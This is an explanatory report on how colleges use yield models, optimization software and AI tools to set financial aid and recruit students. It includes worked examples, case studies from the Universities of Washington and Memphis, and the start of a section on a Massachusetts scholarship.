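# AI Recruitment Agents, College Enrollment Targets and the Interests of Students

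## What do colleges count when they recruit, and what do students need?

Enrollment management is the joint planning of recruitment, admissions and financial aid to reach a college's targets for class size, revenue and student profile. *3 Takeaways on Enrollment Management* (Alonso, 2026) traces the idea to a 1974 memo by Frank Campanella, then executive vice president of Boston College, written when the baby boom had passed and American colleges feared running short of students. Colleges now do much of this work with software. Statistical models predict which admitted students will enroll and help set scholarship amounts, and some colleges also use AI agents that call, text and email prospective students. Colleges buy these tools to fill their classes, and a tool that does this well may or may not be good for a student deciding where to spend several years and a large sum of money.

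### From purchased name to arrival

Admissions offices describe recruitment as a funnel, because fewer students remain at each step. Colleges often start by buying the names and contact details of high-school students from testing organizations and other sellers, then writing to them. A student who answers, visits or fills in a web form becomes an inquiry. Some inquirers apply, and the college admits some of the applicants. Some admitted students pay a deposit to hold a place, and most of them arrive in the fall. The Fashion Institute of Technology (2025), a public college in New York, publishes counts for the lower part of its funnel, and the last column gives those for its associate programs.

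| Stage | What happens | What the college counts | One college, fall 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | The college buys a student's contact details | Names bought, cost per name | |
| Inquiry | The student responds | Inquiries, response rate | |
| Application | The student applies | Applications, and how many are complete | 8,608, of which 5,004 complete |
| Admission | The college offers a place | Acceptance rate | 3,364 (67% of complete applications) |
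| Deposit | The student pays to hold the place | Deposits | 2,014 |
| Arrival | The student enrolls | Class size, yield | 1,883 (56% of those admitted) |

Yield is the share of admitted students who enroll, and 56 percent is high. The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) reported an average yield of 30 percent at four-year nonprofit colleges in fall 2022, with 33 percent at private colleges and 25 percent at public ones. The institute lost 131 students between deposit and arrival, about 6.5 percent of those who had paid. Admissions staff call this loss summer melt.

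Colleges try to raise every one of these counts. The median high-school student gets more than 100 letters and emails from colleges each month, according to a survey that Jon Marcus cites in The Hechinger Report. About 130 colleges in New York State waived their application fees for a month in the fall of 2025. Pace University promises an extra $1,000 a year in aid to applicants who visit the campus and then enroll. Visitors enroll at twice the rate of non-visitors, though the students who visit are presumably keener to begin with. Many colleges also use "direct admission", in which they offer places to students who never applied. In one year, 119 institutions made more than 733,000 such offers through the Common App, a shared application form.

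### What an aid offer contains

Few students at private colleges pay the published price, so explaining the finances of recruitment takes some specific terms. Suppose a private college sends an admitted student the offer below for the first year. The amounts are invented, but the prices are close to the 2026-27 averages for private nonprofit colleges in *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* (Ma, Warner and Edwards, 2026), which are $46,350 for tuition and fees and $67,610 with all other expenses included.

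| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Tuition and fees | $46,000 |
| Housing, food, books, travel | $20,000 |
| **Cost of attendance** | **$66,000** |
| Merit aid from the college | −$16,000 |
| Need-based aid from the college | −$10,000 |
| State grant | −$4,000 |
| **Net price** | **$36,000** |
| Family's expected contribution | −$15,000 |
| **Unmet need** | **$21,000** |

Students receive merit aid for their academic records and need-based aid because they lack means. The college's own grants to this student total $26,000, which is a discount rate of 57 percent on tuition of $46,000. The remaining $20,000 is the college's net tuition revenue from the student. Most colleges provide such grants by collecting less tuition rather than by drawing on a dedicated fund.

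Unmet need is the $21,000 that the student still has to borrow, earn or find elsewhere. A first-year student who depends on their parents can usually borrow $5,500 of it in federal loans. The other $15,500 has to come from wages, private loans, or parents who borrow or pay more than their expected share. The college's net tuition revenue is $20,000 whether the family draws on savings or goes into debt.

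The National Association of College and University Business Officers (NACUBO) surveyed 258 private nonprofit colleges and estimates that their average tuition discount for first-time undergraduates is 57.1 percent in 2025-26, up from 54.5 percent a year earlier, Higher Ed Dive reported. This early estimate may come down. NACUBO's first estimate for 2024-25, which Higher Ed Dive also reported, was 56.3 percent, nearly two points above its current figure for that year.

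### Why colleges need the numbers

The vast majority of colleges rely on tuition, and only a small number of prestigious ones can run on endowments and other income, according to Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*. Endowment figures support this even for private universities that grant doctorates. Ma and colleagues calculate that the richest fifth of these universities have an average endowment of $694,300 per student, but the median for the whole group is $44,000. A university with the median endowment would get about $2,200 per student a year by spending 5 percent of it.

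Each empty seat therefore costs tuition-dependent colleges money. Teaching one more student in a half-full class adds little expense, and the student in the example would bring in close to $20,000 a year, against a median cost of about $2,100 to recruit an undergraduate at a private four-year college. Tuition revenue is also falling. Average net tuition revenue from undergraduates at the colleges in NACUBO's study fell 1.9 percent after inflation in 2024-25. According to SHEEO, the association of state higher education executives, public colleges took in $7,459 per full-time student in 2025, down 3.5 percent after inflation from the year before.

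Enrollment has become harder to plan because students apply to more colleges. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) report in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* that Common App applicants sent an average of 7.06 applications each in the 2025-26 season, up from 6.79 the year before and about 50 percent more than in 2016-17. Colleges overall accept roughly six in ten applicants, so a student who applies to seven might get about four offers but can accept only one. On this rough arithmetic, average yield would be near 25 percent however well admissions offices did their work.

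Freshman applications to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga rose 55 percent between fall 2020 and fall 2025, according to the university's *Applications, Admissions, and Enrollment* (2026). The university admitted 34 percent more students, but the entering class grew only 7 percent, to 2,378, and yield fell from 33.7 to 27.0 percent. Madeleine Rhyneer, a vice president at EAB, a firm that sells enrollment services, would probably not consider this a bad result. Rhyneer argues in *Is your yield rate okay?* (2025) that yield must fall whenever a college's admissions grow faster than its enrollment, and that a college may have to accept this to protect the size of its class. Rhyneer also tells colleges to keep working on yield, which EAB helps them do. But at the most selective colleges, average yield rose from 47 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2024, according to *The Great Yield Divergence*,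 an analysis by the admissions consultancy College Transitions.

The supply of students is also expected to shrink. The number of high-school graduates peaked at about 3.9 million in 2025, and *High school graduates will peak next year*, from the Western Interstate Commission for Higher Education, projects a 13 percent drop to 3.4 million in 2041. The change varies by state, with a projected loss of 32 percent in Illinois and a gain of 15 percent in Tennessee. The decline is slow and has barely begun to show in total enrollment. Undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6 percent in fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), although the number of 18-year-old undergraduates fell 0.7 percent and enrollment at private nonprofit four-year colleges did not grow. A few bad years can be enough to close a small college with thin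 reserves. Hampshire College in Massachusetts will end its academic operations after the fall 2026 semester, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What a student has at stake

A student needs a college that leaves them better off than their next-best option, which may be another college, a job, or a later start. Students can judge an offer only by comparing it with that option, because even an offer with $26,000 in grants may be the worse deal.

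If the student with the $36,000 net price could attend a public university in their own state for $24,000 a year after grants, the private college would cost $48,000 more over four years, if both prices hold. (The average full budget at an in-state public university is $32,030 before grants.) The first-year price is a poor guide to the price of the degree, because tuition tends to rise while many scholarships stay fixed in dollars, and some scholarships lapse if grades drop. A fifth year at the private college would add $36,000 and a year of lost pay. The private college could still be the better choice if the student is much more likely to graduate there or find well-paid work afterwards, or does better in small classes among people they like. But those advantages would have to be worth $48,000 more than what the public university offers, plus interest on whatever part the student borrows.

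The chance of graduating matters most to students who borrow, because those who drop out still have the debt but no degree to show an employer. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Persistence and Retention*, 69.1 percent of students who started college in fall 2024 were still at the same institution a year later, and 8.0 percent had moved to another. The remaining students, about 23 percent, were not at any institution.

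Some students can't afford even the cheaper college. In 2023-24, a public four-year college cost students an average of $1,801 more than they could cover with grants, federal loans and their other expected resources, according to a National College Attainment Network analysis described in *NCAN Data Finds College Becoming Even Less Affordable* (Sanchez, 2026). A persistent recruiter could do a great deal of good for a student whose real alternative is no college at all. When Idaho introduced direct admission, first-time enrollment at the participating public universities rose 11 percent. Some of those students might not have gone to college without the offer, and others may have passed up a different college to accept it. Both groups count equally toward the enrollment figure, though the benefit to each could be very different.

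### Where the interests meet and part

Much of what a recruiter does helps both the college and the student. Between acceptance and the first class, a student has to sort out loans, housing, placement tests, health insurance and immunizations. If the student gives up halfway, the college loses out, and often the student does too. Admissions staff at Augsburg University in Minneapolis now coach admitted students through these steps, as Marcus described in The Hechinger Report. Colleges also have a financial reason to keep students enrolled, because those who drop out stop paying tuition. Even price competition among colleges has helped students on average. First-time students at private nonprofit colleges paid about $20,000 in net tuition and fees before the pandemic and will pay an estimated $17,280 in 2026-27, both in 2026 dollars.

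The average discount doesn't show who received it, however, and the interests of a college and an individual student differ most clearly over price. Each extra dollar of aid the college grants is a dollar of tuition it gives up, so it gains by offering just enough to get the student to enroll, a practice known as aid leveraging. Low-income students often end up with large gaps in their funding, according to New America's *New Book Aims to Bring the Enrollment Management Industry Out* (2024), which introduces a book highly critical of the industry. The college has a stake in graduation, but only a partial one, because a student who leaves after a year has still counted toward the entering class and paid for that year.

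The interests of colleges and students also conflict when another college would suit the student better. An Augsburg counselor told one undecided student to go back and visit the rival university, then "figure out what's best for you." Such advice would rarely help a counselor meet a yield target. Robert Gould, who runs enrollment at Augsburg, thinks it benefits the college anyway, because students who feel well treated tell their classmates and younger siblings. He may be right where a college's leaders are willing to wait for that benefit.

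### Yield as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Yield can serve as a proxy for the quality of a college's offer, since students who compare their options with good information will tend to choose the college that suits them. It tends to become less reliable when someone's job depends on raising it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A college can raise yield by making a better offer, which keeps the proxy useful, but it can also raise yield in ways that do nothing for students. If those ways take less money or effort, pressure to raise yield will favor them.

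Colleges found ways to raise their yield, the share of admitted students who enroll, long before they had AI agents. In 2001 Daniel Golden reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some colleges were rejecting top applicants who seemed likely to go elsewhere, partly to improve their rankings. The Wikipedia article *Yield (college admissions)* calls this practice "yield protection". It raises a college's yield without making anyone more eager to attend, and strong applicants lose an option. Early decision also raises yield. Applicants get better odds of admission in return for a promise to enroll, so nearly all of those admitted count toward yield, but they give up the chance to see what other colleges would have charged them. A student may accept that trade knowingly and be happy with it, but the enrollment raises yield just as much if another college would have been better for the student.

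## How do colleges predict who will enroll and price their aid offers?

To fill a class without giving up more tuition than necessary, a college has to estimate how likely each admitted student is to enroll and how much a larger or smaller aid offer would change that likelihood. Colleges, or more often the firms they hire, use records of past applicants to fit a yield model, which estimates each applicant's probability of enrolling. They then use the model to compare possible sets of aid offers and pick the one that best meets the college's targets.

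### The yield model

The records cover who applied in past years, what aid the college offered them and who enrolled. According to Brookings, the records typically also include high-school grades, test scores, home addresses, demographic details and data from the FAFSA, the federal aid application on which families report their finances. Colleges frequently add signs of interest, such as how many recruitment events an applicant attended and what share of the college's emails they read. The Northern Alberta Institute of Technology (NAIT), a Canadian polytechnic, uses 27 predictors, including the timing of the application and the number of times the student dealt with the admissions office, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning* (Ondrus and De, 2025).

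Vendors mention logistic regression more often than any other method. It gives each student a probability of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + βa))

where the x's are facts about the student, such as grades or distance from campus, and a is the aid offered. A computer picks the weights that best fit what past applicants did. Other colleges use decision trees or neural networks, which can capture more complicated patterns but are harder to inspect. Whatever the method, staff can enter a new applicant's details, change only the aid, and see how the predicted probability moves. The result is a curve for each student, and its steepness is the student's price sensitivity. In the formula, β controls how steep it is.

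Colleges use the probabilities for more than setting aid. Officials at the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Higher Ed Dive in 2023 that their software, from a company called Othot, also helps them decide where admissions staff should spend their time.

Signs of interest are the most awkward input. A student who has toured the campus twice and opens every email probably wants to come, so a college could conclude that a small aid offer will be enough. Nathan Mueller, who designed the aid optimization service at EAB, told Higher Ed Dive that such signals have predictive value and that EAB looks at them to understand price sensitivity. EAB advises its clients not to use them to decide how much aid a student gets, but clients can ignore that advice. Colleges do collect the data. The *2025 Marketing and Recruitment Practices for Undergraduate Students Report* (2025), a survey by the enrollment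 firm Ruffalo Noel Levitz, lists scoring students' online behavior among the practices that colleges rated most effective.

### Good at sizing a class, poor at picking individuals

The most detailed public account of a yield model is in a University of Washington doctoral dissertation, *Leveraging large-scale educational data to examine the freshman experience using machine learning* (Aulck, 2019). Aulck used records of 72,589 out-of-state American applicants between 2014 and 2017, of whom 5,081 enrolled, with 108 features for each applicant. About a third had not filed a FAFSA, so Aulck used another model to estimate their financial details. Aulck left out race and gender to avoid explicit discrimination, but acknowledged that other features could still be correlated with them.

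Aulck trained seven kinds of model on 80 percent of the records and tested them on the rest. The one Aulck chose, which adds together many small decision trees, was right for 93.1 percent of the test applicants, but predicting that nobody would enroll would have been right for 92.8 percent. Aulck found it easy to identify people who would not enroll, but not those who would. A fairer measure is how often the model ranks a random enrollee above a random non-enrollee, which it did about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. Even this figure probably overstates the model's skill, because the records included applicants the university had rejected, who could not enroll. The model had no feature for admission, but it could score well partly by spotting weak applications. Ranking admitted students, which a college needs to do when it sets aid, is presumably harder.

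This is because most applicants apply to several colleges, and none of those colleges can see what the others have offered.

Predictions for a whole class are much better because individual errors tend to cancel. Suppose a college admits 1,000 students and each has a 30 percent chance of enrolling. Nobody can say which ones will come. If they decide independently, though, the class will have about 300 students, and it will land between 270 and 330 around 95 percent of the time. Aulck's model predicted 1,049 enrollees in the test data, and 1,032 had enrolled. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, since Aulck had set the cut-off for counting someone as an enrollee so that predicted and actual totals would roughly agree.)

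Errors cancel only if the model is right on average for the group being predicted. NAIT's model was 87 percent accurate across the institute's applicants, but Ondrus and De found that it underestimated yield among domestic business students by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the group. For 135 students, an error of 13 points means that about 18 more enroll than predicted. Ondrus and De corrected for these errors before using the model to judge a new award of 1,000 Canadian dollars. The corrected model predicted that 71 percent of the 119 students with the award would have enrolled without it, while 92 percent enrolled with it. Students with no award enrolled at about the predicted rate, so a general rise in yield that term probably doesn't explain the difference. The institute competes with several others in the same city for business students, which may be why a small award seems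 to have had a large effect. The same amount might do very little elsewhere, so each college has to estimate price sensitivity from its own applicants.

### From probabilities to prices

Colleges can vary their offers because they post a high price and discount from it, a practice economists call price discrimination. Brookings' *Financial aid for students without financial need* explains that few colleges post a lower price instead because they would collect less from families willing to pay more and lose the marketing value of a high price combined with a flattering award.

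Let T be tuition, aᵢ the aid offered to student i, and pᵢ(aᵢ) the probability that the student enrolls with that much aid. The college can expect pᵢ(aᵢ) × (T − aᵢ) in net tuition revenue from the student. Aid leveraging, in its revenue-maximizing form, means choosing every aᵢ so as to

maximize Σ pᵢ(aᵢ) × (T − aᵢ)

subject to Σ pᵢ(aᵢ) × aᵢ ≤ B and L ≤ Σ pᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ U

where B is the aid budget, and L and U are the smallest and largest class the college will accept.

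In a hypothetical example of what the formula rewards, a college charges $30,000 in tuition and can offer each of two students either $5,000 or $15,000 in aid. Student A is strongly attached to the college, and Student B is undecided.

| Student | Aid offered | Probability of enrolling | Tuition left after aid | Expected revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5,000 | 0.80 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
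| A | $15,000 | 0.85 | $15,000 | $12,750 |
| B | $5,000 | 0.20 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| B | $15,000 | 0.50 | $15,000 | $7,500 |

The college expects the most revenue, $27,500, if it gives A the small award and B the large one. If it swapped the awards, it would expect $17,750 in revenue and fewer students (1.05 instead of 1.30). It would also expect to spend more on aid ($13,750 instead of $11,500), because A would probably enroll and receive the $15,000.

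The extra $10,000 raises revenue by making the student more likely to enroll, and lowers it by giving a discount to a student who might have enrolled anyway. For B, the 30-point rise in probability is worth 0.30 × $15,000 = $4,500 and the discount costs 0.20 × $10,000 = $2,000, so the college gains $2,500. For A, the rise is worth only 0.05 × $15,000 = $750 and the discount costs 0.80 × $10,000 = $8,000, so the college loses $7,250. Mueller described the same balance to Higher Ed Dive, saying that EAB looks for the point at which one more dollar of aid would still raise enrollment but would start to lower revenue.

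In calculus terms, and leaving the budget and class-size limits aside, that point is where p′(a) × (T − a) = p(a). With a logistic curve, p′(a) equals βp(1 − p), and the condition simplifies to

T − a = 1 / (β(1 − p))

The left side is the tuition the student pays, which rises with their probability of enrolling and falls with their price sensitivity. Fitting a logistic curve through the two invented points for each student gives a best offer to B of about $15,300. The best offer to A is no aid, because at full price A would still enroll with a probability of about 0.77 and bring in an expected $23,100.

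Financial need affects the formula only by changing the probabilities. If B is the poorer student and hesitates because of money, the larger award goes to the student who needs it. But if A comes from a poor family, lives nearby and has no other college within reach, A pays more because A has fewer choices, and B, who may be well off and have three other offers, gets the discount. The formula also leaves out what happens after the student arrives, such as debt or graduation.

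Some economists have found that poorer students can gain when colleges consider price sensitivity instead of merit. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (Biró, Hassidim and colleagues, 2022) describes a college with two places, only one of them state-funded. A rich student with the better record would attend with or without funding, and a poor student would attend only with it. If the funded place goes to the rich student on merit, the poor student stays away, but if it goes to the poor student, both enroll. The researchers also simulated Hungary's 2007 admissions using applicants' submitted preferences, withholding funded places from those who had shown that they cared very little about funding. About 2,100 more applicants won a place and 600 lost one, and those who gained came from poorer backgrounds on average than those who lost. But Hungary had a fixed number of funded places,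 so a place withheld from one student could go to another. An American college that saves $10,000 on one student's aid can spend it on another student or on something else.

A college that instead wanted only to enroll as many students as possible, and had the money, would offer $15,000 to both A and B. It would expect to enroll 1.35 students and collect only $20,250, so colleges with this goal need a firm limit on aid. Bergman, Huang and colleagues (2019) used such a problem in *JANOS* to demonstrate their optimization software. The goal was to maximize expected enrollment, Σ pᵢ(aᵢ), with offers between $0 and $25,000 and a total budget of $2,000 per admitted student. They compared their solution with a simple rule that gives $25,000 to the most price-sensitive students until the money runs out. With 1,000 simulated students, the expected class rose from 872 to 887. The students and their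 responses were randomly generated, and real yields are far below 88 percent, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a real college would gain. Still, even the simple rule ranks students by their response to money, and the software improves on it by spreading the awards more carefully.

### The University of Washington study

Aulck also worked with two colleagues to design scholarships that the university offered to real students. The scholarships were for American freshmen from outside the state, who pay higher tuition. Every admitted student in this group was eligible without applying for one, regardless of financial need. Each year the university offered tens of millions of dollars in these scholarships and paid out millions, because most of the students went elsewhere. Outside consultants had planned the awards until the university took over for the class entering in 2018.

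When the first offers had to go out, the university did not yet know everyone it would admit. Aulck therefore designed the awards on the previous year's 9,479 admitted students, after checking that the two years' applicants were similar. Aulck ranked them by an academic score from the admissions office, broke ties by grades and then by test scores, and cut the list into 20 bins of equal size. Everyone in a bin would get the same award. A complete strategy was thus a list of 20 dollar amounts, and administrators set the conditions it had to meet:

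- The money spent on students who enrolled had to stay within one budget, and the total offered within another.
- The share of admitted students with an award had to be close to a target.
- Stronger students could never get less than weaker ones.
- Awards had to be multiples of $300, so that they would divide evenly over three terms, and could not fall below a minimum.

Aulck searched for the best award strategy with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modeled on natural selection. The program began with 1,000 random strategies. It scored each one by the number of students the yield model predicted would enroll, and lowered the score of any that broke the limits on spending or on the share of students with awards. A strategy that overspent by 10 percent retained about 83 percent of its score. The program kept the best tenth and replaced the rest by swapping stretches of awards between pairs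 of good strategies and changing some amounts at random. After 20 generations, Aulck chose the strategy with the highest score.

Aulck forecast the size of the class by counting every student with a predicted enrollment probability of at least 0.22 as enrolled. An award that raises a student's probability from 0.21 to 0.23 therefore adds a whole student to the forecast, while one that raises it from 0.02 to 0.20 adds none. Bergman and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up the probabilities.

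The search favored small awards, while the consultants' plans had mostly favored larger ones or spread awards fairly evenly. Administrators had set the minimum at the lowest award the university had ever given, a discount of somewhere between 8 and 12 percent of tuition. After seeing the early results, they cut the minimum in half, and some students in the 2018 class got awards worth only 4 to 8 percent.

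Yield among out-of-state students had been 10 to 12 percent in the four previous years. Aulck's model predicted 13.9 percent for 2018, and the actual figure was 14.8 percent. That was 23.3 percent above the top of the earlier range. Aulck credits the increase with hundreds of additional students and millions of dollars in yearly tuition, and the university kept the method.

The result is striking, but the university had no control group. It gave the new awards to the whole class, so that class can only be compared with classes from other years. Aulck reports that admission rates and other conditions hardly changed, but says a controlled experiment would be needed to attribute the rise to the awards. The result was nearly a percentage point above the prediction, which might mean the awards worked better than expected or something else raised yield in 2018.

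The yield model was also predictive, not causal. It learned from differences between students who got different awards, and those students differed in other ways too. The 2018 class shows how misleading this can be:

| Award, as a share of the largest | Students | Share who enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,378 | 17.1% |
| 18% | 900 | 14.4% |
| 36% | 4,025 | 12.4% |
| 64% | 916 | 10.7% |
| 86% | 504 | 8.3% |
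| 100% | 454 | 5.7% |

Scholarships appear to drive students away in these figures because the largest awards went to the strongest students, who had the most choice. A model that includes grades and test scores can correct for some of this, but not for rival offers it has no data on. The problem may also grow over time because, as Brookings points out, each new model learns from offers that an earlier model helped to set.

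In a follow-up study, Aulck used regression discontinuity to try to isolate the effect of the awards. Students just above and just below the cut-off for a larger award are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in enrollment at the cut-off is probably due to the money. Three of the five cut-offs were suitable for this method. Aulck made four estimates at each, varying how many students to include and how to model the trend. The estimated effect on enrollment ranged from 8 to 27 percentage points at the cut-off for the smallest award, from 10 to 15 points at the next cut-off, and from −5 to 1 at the one after that. Only four of the twelve estimates were statistically significant.

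Aulck calls this weak evidence that awards helped among students with lower academic scores. The larger estimates are hard to believe as they stand, because only 12 to 17 percent of the students in those groups enrolled, and the largest estimate comes from only 64 students. The study's results are consistent with the search's selection of small awards over large ones, but they cannot show whether the new plan as a whole did better than the consultants' plans.

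The follow-up covers 8,177 admitted students, of whom 1,030 enrolled, a yield of 12.6 percent. This is lower than 14.8 percent, possibly because the file contains only students with available data. If 12.6 percent were the more accurate figure, most of the improvement would disappear.

### What vendors sell

Most colleges hire specialist firms to predict enrollment and price aid offers. In 2021 Brookings found that staff and consultants usually still searched for an aid formula themselves. They might propose $5,000 for the bottom third of applicants by grades and test scores, $10,000 for the middle third and $15,000 for the top, use a yield model to predict who would enroll, and adjust the proposal. Vendors told Brookings that a family's expected contribution is also a prominent factor, and that colleges can sort students by high school, distance from campus or eligibility for a Pell grant,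 the main federal grant for low-income students. A financial aid officer can still change an individual offer, for example when a student has a better one from another college.

Brookings reported that software from at least one vendor, Othot, could search for the best aid offers itself, and that its default setting was to minimize scholarship aid while maintaining enrollment. If every student is charged the same tuition, this is equivalent to maximizing expected revenue at a fixed enrollment, because expected revenue is tuition multiplied by the expected number of students, minus expected aid. A college can change the setting, but the default matters if, as Brookings suspects, few of the people using such software have a technical background.

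EAB, by contrast, says on its website that it does not believe in "a black box approach" and that it combines AI with consultants who test changes to awards before a college commits to them. One of its consultants describes trying out more need-based aid for students who just miss eligibility for a Pell grant. The consultant writes that revenue goes up in some of these trials and stays flatter in others, but that in those cases the change suits the college's mission. Mueller told Higher Ed Dive that EAB would never want a college to follow the math without regard to its other goals. Wes Butterfield of Ruffalo Noel Levitz said that aid strategies can also take graduation into account.

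These firms also dispute that algorithms reduce aid. EAB argues that algorithms are more likely to encourage increases, because more aid can bring in more students and revenue. The two-student example shows both effects, since B gets a larger offer than a flat $5,000 and A gets a smaller offer than a flat $15,000. Which effect is larger at a real college depends on how many students resemble A and what the college was offering before. The firms' success stories tend to feature savings. Brookings cites one from EAB in which a university's discount rate fell from about 22 to 16 percent while net tuition grew by a third. EAB's *Grow Revenue and Enrollment with Optimized Aid* (2026) describes, under pseudonyms, a graduate school that doubled its enrollment without spending more on aid and a law school that raised its revenue by 60 percent. Firms have every reason to publish their best results,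 so these cases show at most what is possible, and the average client may see much less.

Independent evidence is scarce. For *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education*, Tzanoulinou, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026) searched two research databases for empirical studies of AI and costs at public universities. They found 21, only two of which dealt with scholarships or other financial aid. Brookings mentions a simulation at Southern Illinois University Carbondale in which a method similar to Aulck's raised yield substantially, but the university didn't try the method because its leadership changed.

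A method that works for one college may stop working once its competitors adopt it. According to Brookings' research on students without financial need, a discount brings in extra revenue until other colleges match it, and then each has to discount further. Brookings reports that such discounts were already widespread in 2024-25, when 64.5 percent of private colleges with small endowments gave merit aid to more than four in five of their students without financial need.

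### How common these tools are

The number of colleges using these methods depends heavily on what one counts. Brookings estimated in 2021 that at least 700 American institutions used enrollment algorithms, by adding up the main vendors' client numbers. The vendor EAB had about 200 clients for aid optimization in 2023. Its *Financial Aid Optimization for Graduate and Professional Programs* now lists 250, more than 40 of them graduate and professional schools. According to Government Technology's *Amid Tightening Budgets, Data Drives Financial Aid Strategy*, more than 60 percent of institutions use some kind of analytics in their financial aid work.

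*Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower number. In its July 2025 survey of admissions offices at four-year colleges, 13 percent said they used AI for statistical enrollment analytics, and half said they were considering it. About 2,800 institutions received the survey and 345 answered, so those that replied may not be typical. The wording probably matters more, since an admissions director whose consultant has run logistic regressions for fifteen years may not think of that as AI. The financial aid office, rather than admissions, may also handle this work.

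These figures suggest that most colleges now use some data analysis in setting aid and that several hundred pay a vendor for predictive models. The number that let software search for the offers, as Aulck did, is unknown. Brookings could not determine this number in 2021, and Bloem and colleagues did not ask about it.

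## Are students worse off when aid is set to maximize enrollment?

Some students are probably worse off, and others probably gain. The effect depends mostly on what each student would have done without the offer, and a yield model has no data on that. There is little direct evidence because colleges and vendors rarely publish what happened to the students whose aid they set. The most useful studies are a simulation at one public university, an evaluation of a state scholarship that changed where students enrolled, and economists' estimates of who pays more when colleges can vary their prices.

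### A simulation at the University of Memphis

*Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education* (Phan, Wright and Decent, 2022) used records of 7,564 American applicants who had filed a FAFSA and been admitted as freshmen for fall 2020 to the University of Memphis, a public university in Tennessee. Of these, 2,340 (31 percent) enrolled. As in the University of Washington study, a yield model made of many small decision trees predicted who would enroll, and a search program looked for a better set of awards. Unlike the Washington program, this one set need-based grants as well as merit awards and could optimize for several goals at once.

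The search started from an estimate of the university's existing plan. At each step the program raised or lowered one award slightly, predicted who would enroll, scored the outcome, and kept the change if the score improved. Early on it also accepted some slightly worse plans so that it would not settle on a mediocre one. Administrators limited the number and size of the awards, and the largest merit award could be four times the largest need-based grant.

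Phan and colleagues measured affordability by the average unmet need of the students expected to enroll:

average unmet need = Σ pᵢ × (cost of attendance − family contribution − Pell grant − university grants) ÷ Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is student i's probability of enrolling. They also counted "accessibility", the expected number of enrollees who get some aid from the university and whose unmet need is above a threshold set by the university. The table gives the predicted changes from what actually happened in 2020.

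| What the search aimed at | Enrollment | Net tuition revenue | Accessibility | Average unmet need | Aid budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrollment only | +32% | +29% | +189% | +$3,320 | +48% |
| Enrollment and low unmet need | +17% | −26% | +132% | −$403 | +191% |
| Enrollment, low unmet need and revenue | +8.3% | +6.9% | +124% | +$825 | +16% |
| The same three goals, a cautious plan | +1.3% | +0.1% | +105% | +$3 | +6.5% |

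Maximizing enrollment alone looks good for the university, which would gain about 750 students and nearly a third more revenue, but the average student would have to find another $3,320 a year. When Phan and colleagues also aimed to keep unmet need low, its average fell slightly, but the aid budget almost tripled and the university lost a quarter of its revenue, which few public universities could afford. Adding revenue as a third goal gave more moderate results.

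Phan and colleagues picked the cautious plan and six others from 235 because these seven kept the aid budget within 7 percent of its actual level and average unmet need within $500. The cautious plan nearly doubles need-based grants and cuts merit awards by only 2 percent. This costs little because need-based grants originally made up only about 9 percent of the university's aid budget, a share implied by the percentages that Phan and colleagues report.

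Much of the doubling in access for 6.5 percent more aid comes from how accessibility is defined. A needy student who would have enrolled anyway counts as soon as the university gives them any grant. Read literally, the definition also excludes a student whose grant brings their unmet need below the threshold. The cautious plan adds only about 30 students to the class, so unless very few students met the definition before, most of the doubling must come from students who were already likely to enroll and would now get some aid. The aid would still help them, but it would not mean that twice as many poor students could attend.

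The yield model's accuracy also looks suspiciously high. The model ranked a random enrollee above a random non-enrollee about 96 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Aulck's model at Washington. Most of its predictive power came from one feature, a student's money from other sources, typically loans. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that students depend heavily on borrowing, but students often arrange loans after deciding to enroll, so the model may have been predicting the decision partly from its consequences. If so, its forecasts of how students would respond to different grants deserve little trust. The bolder plans also multiplied need-based aid several times over, far outside the range of offers the model learned from. All of these results are predictions, and Phan and colleagues warn that universities should not adopt the plans without adjustment.

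### When higher unmet need is a harm

Average unmet need can rise without making anyone worse off. If a university enrolls more poor students and changes nothing for the rest, the average goes up because the new students have more unmet need. Phan and colleagues make this argument themselves, noting that students who never get access don't have to pay for it.

The paper's figures allow a rough check of whether new students could account for the whole $3,320 increase in average unmet need. Enrollment rises by 32 percent, so new students would make up about 24 percent of the class. Their unmet need would then have to be about $13,700 higher than that of the existing students to explain the increase. That is possible for students from very poor families, but it is a lot to borrow or earn each year on top of what their classmates already have to find.

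Existing students probably lost something too. Phan and colleagues describe a group of plans with almost the same increase in unmet need ($3,322) that cut merit awards by an average of 46 percent to pay for many more need-based grants. A student who had counted on a merit award would pay more under such a plan. Some of those students could easily afford it and others could not, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

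Whether the new students gain depends on their next-best option, which the simulation leaves out. Its measure of affordability, average unmet need, is also flawed because a university can lower it either by giving poor students more money or by enrolling fewer of them.

### A small award that changed where students went

A scholarship in Massachusetts gives much better evidence on what happens when aid changes a student's choice of college. Since 2005, the John and Abigail Adams Scholarship has offered a tuition waiver at the state's public colleges to public high-school students whose test scores are in the top quarter of their district and meet certain minimum standards. The first winners got a letter promising "four years of free tuition", but fees, which the scholarship did not cover, made up most of the price at these colleges. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tuition was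 $1,714 a year and mandatory fees were $7,566, so the award was worth at most $6,856 over four years.

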